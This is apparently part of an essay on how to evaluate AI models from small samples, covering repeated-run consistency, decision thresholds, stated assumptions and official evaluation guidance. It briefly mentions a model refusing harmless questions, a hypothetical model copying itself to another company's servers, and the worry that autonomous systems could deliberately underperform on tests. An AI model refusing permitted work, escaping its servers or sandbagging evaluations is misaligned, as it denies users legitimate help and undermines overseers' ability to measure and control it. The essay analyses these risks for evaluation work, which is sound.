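The gap between what a model can do and what it does consistently is large even on easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and they used the results to estimate how often it would be right in 16 attempts at each family, four per variant.

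| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Only the third column matters for an existence claim, and the best and worst models score nearly the same there.

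Single-try accuracy isn't enough to predict consistency. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly over all its attempts, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 attempts only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually does so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model never got right and half to run-to-run variation.

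The ministry has the same problem with its three rejected reports. It ran each question only once, so it can't tell whether the model always fails on those three questions or only sometimes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) stresses that this difference matters in practice. If a system always fails on the same tasks, users can learn to avoid those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably, they have to check everything. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models and want evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. Four more runs on each of the three questions would take the ministry about 72 more hours of reading, which is longer than the original evaluation took.

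These results don't show how large the gap is for reports. The questions in Humanity's First Exam are short, the researchers kept only those that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People aren't perfectly consistent either. They answered the original question correctly in 91% of families on a single attempt, and nobody tested them on repeated attempts.

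### Better statistics, or no number at all

When a sample is small, one option is to use the best available statistics and make no quantitative claim if they can't support one. El Filali and Bedar (2026) state the view behind this approach in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*: "A single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing". They point out that people trust an aircraft because it has flown many times in different conditions.

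The best argument for this position concerns how people use results. A developer can explain that finding no danger in a few tests doesn't rule it out, but many executives and officials will hear only that the tests found nothing. They have a strong incentive to hear it that way if a product's release depends on it. A company that loses money because of a test may also challenge the result in court, where a method that other scientists accept will hold up better than one team's impression. Aviation took decades to develop standards of this kind, and evaluators who publish numbers from a handful of runs may make it harder for the AI field to do the same.

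Statistical models that separate different sources of variation can also extract more from the same data. NIST's report AI 800-3 finds that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST demonstrates them on 22 language models and three standard benchmarks, which provide far more results than ten policy reports.

El Filali and Bedar's statement is too strong for existence claims, since a single correct proof of an open conjecture shows that a model can produce one. But they are writing about systems people will depend on, where the claim of interest is usually a rate. Refusing to give a number also has a downside, because the ministry will decide whether to use the model anyway, and it will probably decide better with "40% to 89%" than with nothing.

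### Acting on a demonstration

Others hold that, for many decisions about danger, a well-documented demonstration that a model did something harmful in a particular setup is enough to act on. If a model copies itself to another company's servers, a regulator doesn't need to know whether the model would do so in 5% or 50% of attempts before asking for better security.

Defenders of demonstrations also argue that the alternative sets an impossible standard, because an evaluator would have to search endless setups to show that no prompt or tool could ever get a model to do something. Few industries meet such a standard. Aircraft engineers, for example, specify the conditions in which a plane may fly, test it in those, and keep it out of the rest. On this view, AI developers should restrict where a model operates and get very good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly.

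This works well when somebody finds one. When nobody does, the developer has to assume that a skilled team would have found one if the danger were real, which is again an absence claim. The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and speed describe most of the conditions that matter for a flight, while people use language models for almost anything.

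A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that policymakers usually choose between imperfect evidence and none, and that the first data point is the most valuable. He asks for a clear account of what the evaluators did, enough context to interpret the result, and a plan for acting on it. The plan is easy to forget, but if the ministry would use the model whatever the experts said, their 60 hours of reading were wasted.

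### Joining several kinds of evidence

The remaining position is that a conclusion should rest on an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. In addition to getting the experts' verdicts, the ministry could have someone compare a sample of the reports' claims with their sources, ask an outsider to try to refute one report, and inspect the logs for human help. Each kind of evidence can reveal problems that the others miss. For instance, experts assessing the argument may not open the sources, and someone who checks claims against the sources may not notice that the argument ignores half of them.

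How much several checks help depends on how independent they are. Suppose the ministry starts with a 20% probability that the model's reports are sound enough to use, then gets three favourable results, each three times as likely if the reports are sound as if they are not. If the results are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%. If the second and third results only repeat the first, perhaps because the same expert produced all three, the odds rise to 3:4, or 43%.

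For claims that a model is safe or ready for use, I don't see an alternative to this kind of argument, because no single test can rule out bad luck, weak prompting and unsuitable tasks all at once. Each piece of evidence still needs its own statistical estimate of uncertainty. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the ratios, and that a long argument gives its author many places to hide a weak step. For a simple existence claim, a full argument of this kind is often unnecessary.

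### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence is enough also depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a good report saves the ministry €5,000 of staff time. If civil servants use the reports only as first drafts, a bad one might waste €1,000 of checking. In general, if a good report gains b and a bad one loses c, the model is worth using when its success rate is above

c/(b + c)

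which is 17% in this case. If the ministry publishes the reports unread and a bad one costs €50,000 to put right, the threshold is 91%.

The interval of 40% to 89% lies above the first threshold and below the second. So although ten reports give only a vague idea of the model's success rate, they are enough to conclude that the model is worth using for first drafts and that the ministry shouldn't publish its reports unread. If a bad report cost €15,000, the threshold would be 75%, which is inside the interval, so the ministry would need more reports to decide.

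For a dangerous capability, the costs are far more lopsided. Suppose safeguards cost a developer €1 million and would prevent a €1 billion loss if the model has the capability. The safeguards are worth having if the probability that it does is above 0.1%. Suppose this probability starts at 10%, a capable model passes a test in 20% of attempts, and graders wrongly pass an incapable model in 2% of attempts. One pass raises the probability to 53%, far above the 0.1% needed to justify the safeguards.

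To justify removing them, the model would have to fail 24 times in a row. This assumes good prompting. If there is a 5% chance that the evaluators' prompts were so weak that a capable model would never pass, the probability that the model is capable can't fall below about 0.55%, however many times it fails. To lower it further, the evaluators would have to improve the prompts, add tools, or train a version of the model specifically for the task.

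Developers already reason somewhat like this. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic holds the second judgement, an absence claim, "with some uncertainty", and it kept the previous model's biological safeguards on the version for general use. The evidence includes both human-run and automated evaluations. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists testing by experts and trials of how much the model helps people.

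Outsiders have accepted similar reasoning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing evaluations reveal a limited amount, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in introducing stricter safeguards earlier. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, didn't systematically check whether determined users could bypass the safeguards on some recent models. Partly because of that uncertainty, it still treats the models' potential to help experts plan as a critical concern.

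Precautions have drawbacks too, and a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests. In Humanity's First Exam, where every question is harmless, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Evaluators should measure drawbacks like these as well as the danger, because the threshold depends on both.

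### Stating the assumptions behind a safety claim

The 5% chance of weak prompting in the example is an assumption, and safety reports rarely spell out such assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list and defend them. They identify three for tests of an existing model: the evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Predictions about future models require seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

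The second assumption means different things for different claims. A failed test shows that a model isn't dangerous only if a model must be able to pass the test to do the harm. If it could cause the harm by another route, failing would show very little. To conclude from a pass that the model is dangerous, we need to know that passing the test is sufficient for doing the harm. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had influenced simulated people rather than real ones.

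The ministry could write a similar list for its claim that the model doesn't invent statistics:

- The experts would recognise an invented statistic.
- Next year's questions will resemble last year's.
- Staff will use the same prompts as the evaluators.

It could test the first by planting a few false figures in reports before the experts read them. The list takes minutes to write and shows where more evidence would help most.

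Besides disclosure, Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the justifications, and they want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that might act on their own, since such systems could deliberately do badly on tests or find ways to cause harm that no human considered. Their rule would therefore halt much of the most advanced development. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator who wouldn't could still require only disclosure.

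Even basic disclosure has been incomplete. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met only 8 of 22 applicable reporting criteria for its long-form biological risk questions.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance barely covers how to judge long documents. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document that covers only automated evaluations. It explicitly excludes "expert capability assessment", which it defines as using specialist knowledge to judge whether AI systems can do specialised work at a professional level. It also excludes the interpretation of results, studies of how much a model helps people, and the small-sample tests that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

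The guidance partly covers long answers, because it includes open-ended tasks that a model judge scores with a rubric. If the ministry had a model grade its reports, the guidance would apply, including its advice to check the model's grades against people's. But it doesn't specify how many experts should read the reports or what to do when they disagree.

NIST has a similar focus in its draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's request for comments on the draft, acknowledges that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and says the agency expects to publish guidelines for other types later. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft describes automated benchmarks as less effective for evaluations that are subjective or involve people,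 and asks evaluators to report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. Expert reading of policy reports would be a subjective evaluation in this sense, so it falls outside the draft's main subject.

The international network's earlier list of agreed practices, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced in February, also concerns automated evaluations. Two NIST projects are partial exceptions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the first, a programme that combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers. The second, which NIST announced in August 2026, is a broader framework that organisations can adapt to their own uses when assessing the real-world effects of AI systems.

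El Filali and Bedar observe that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods but gives little guidance on what those methods are. The EU's code of practice for such models also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, which are reasonable goals for expert grading too.

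Some of the official advice also works well for long documents, such as defining in advance what the evaluation measures, keeping full logs, and reporting intervals. Other advice depends on having many test items. The international network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final result. With ten policy questions, the final result would be based on only two or three reports. If there were two and the experts approved both, the interval for the success rate would run from 34% to 100%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. The ministry would do better to tune its prompts on one or two extra questions and keep all ten for the final result.
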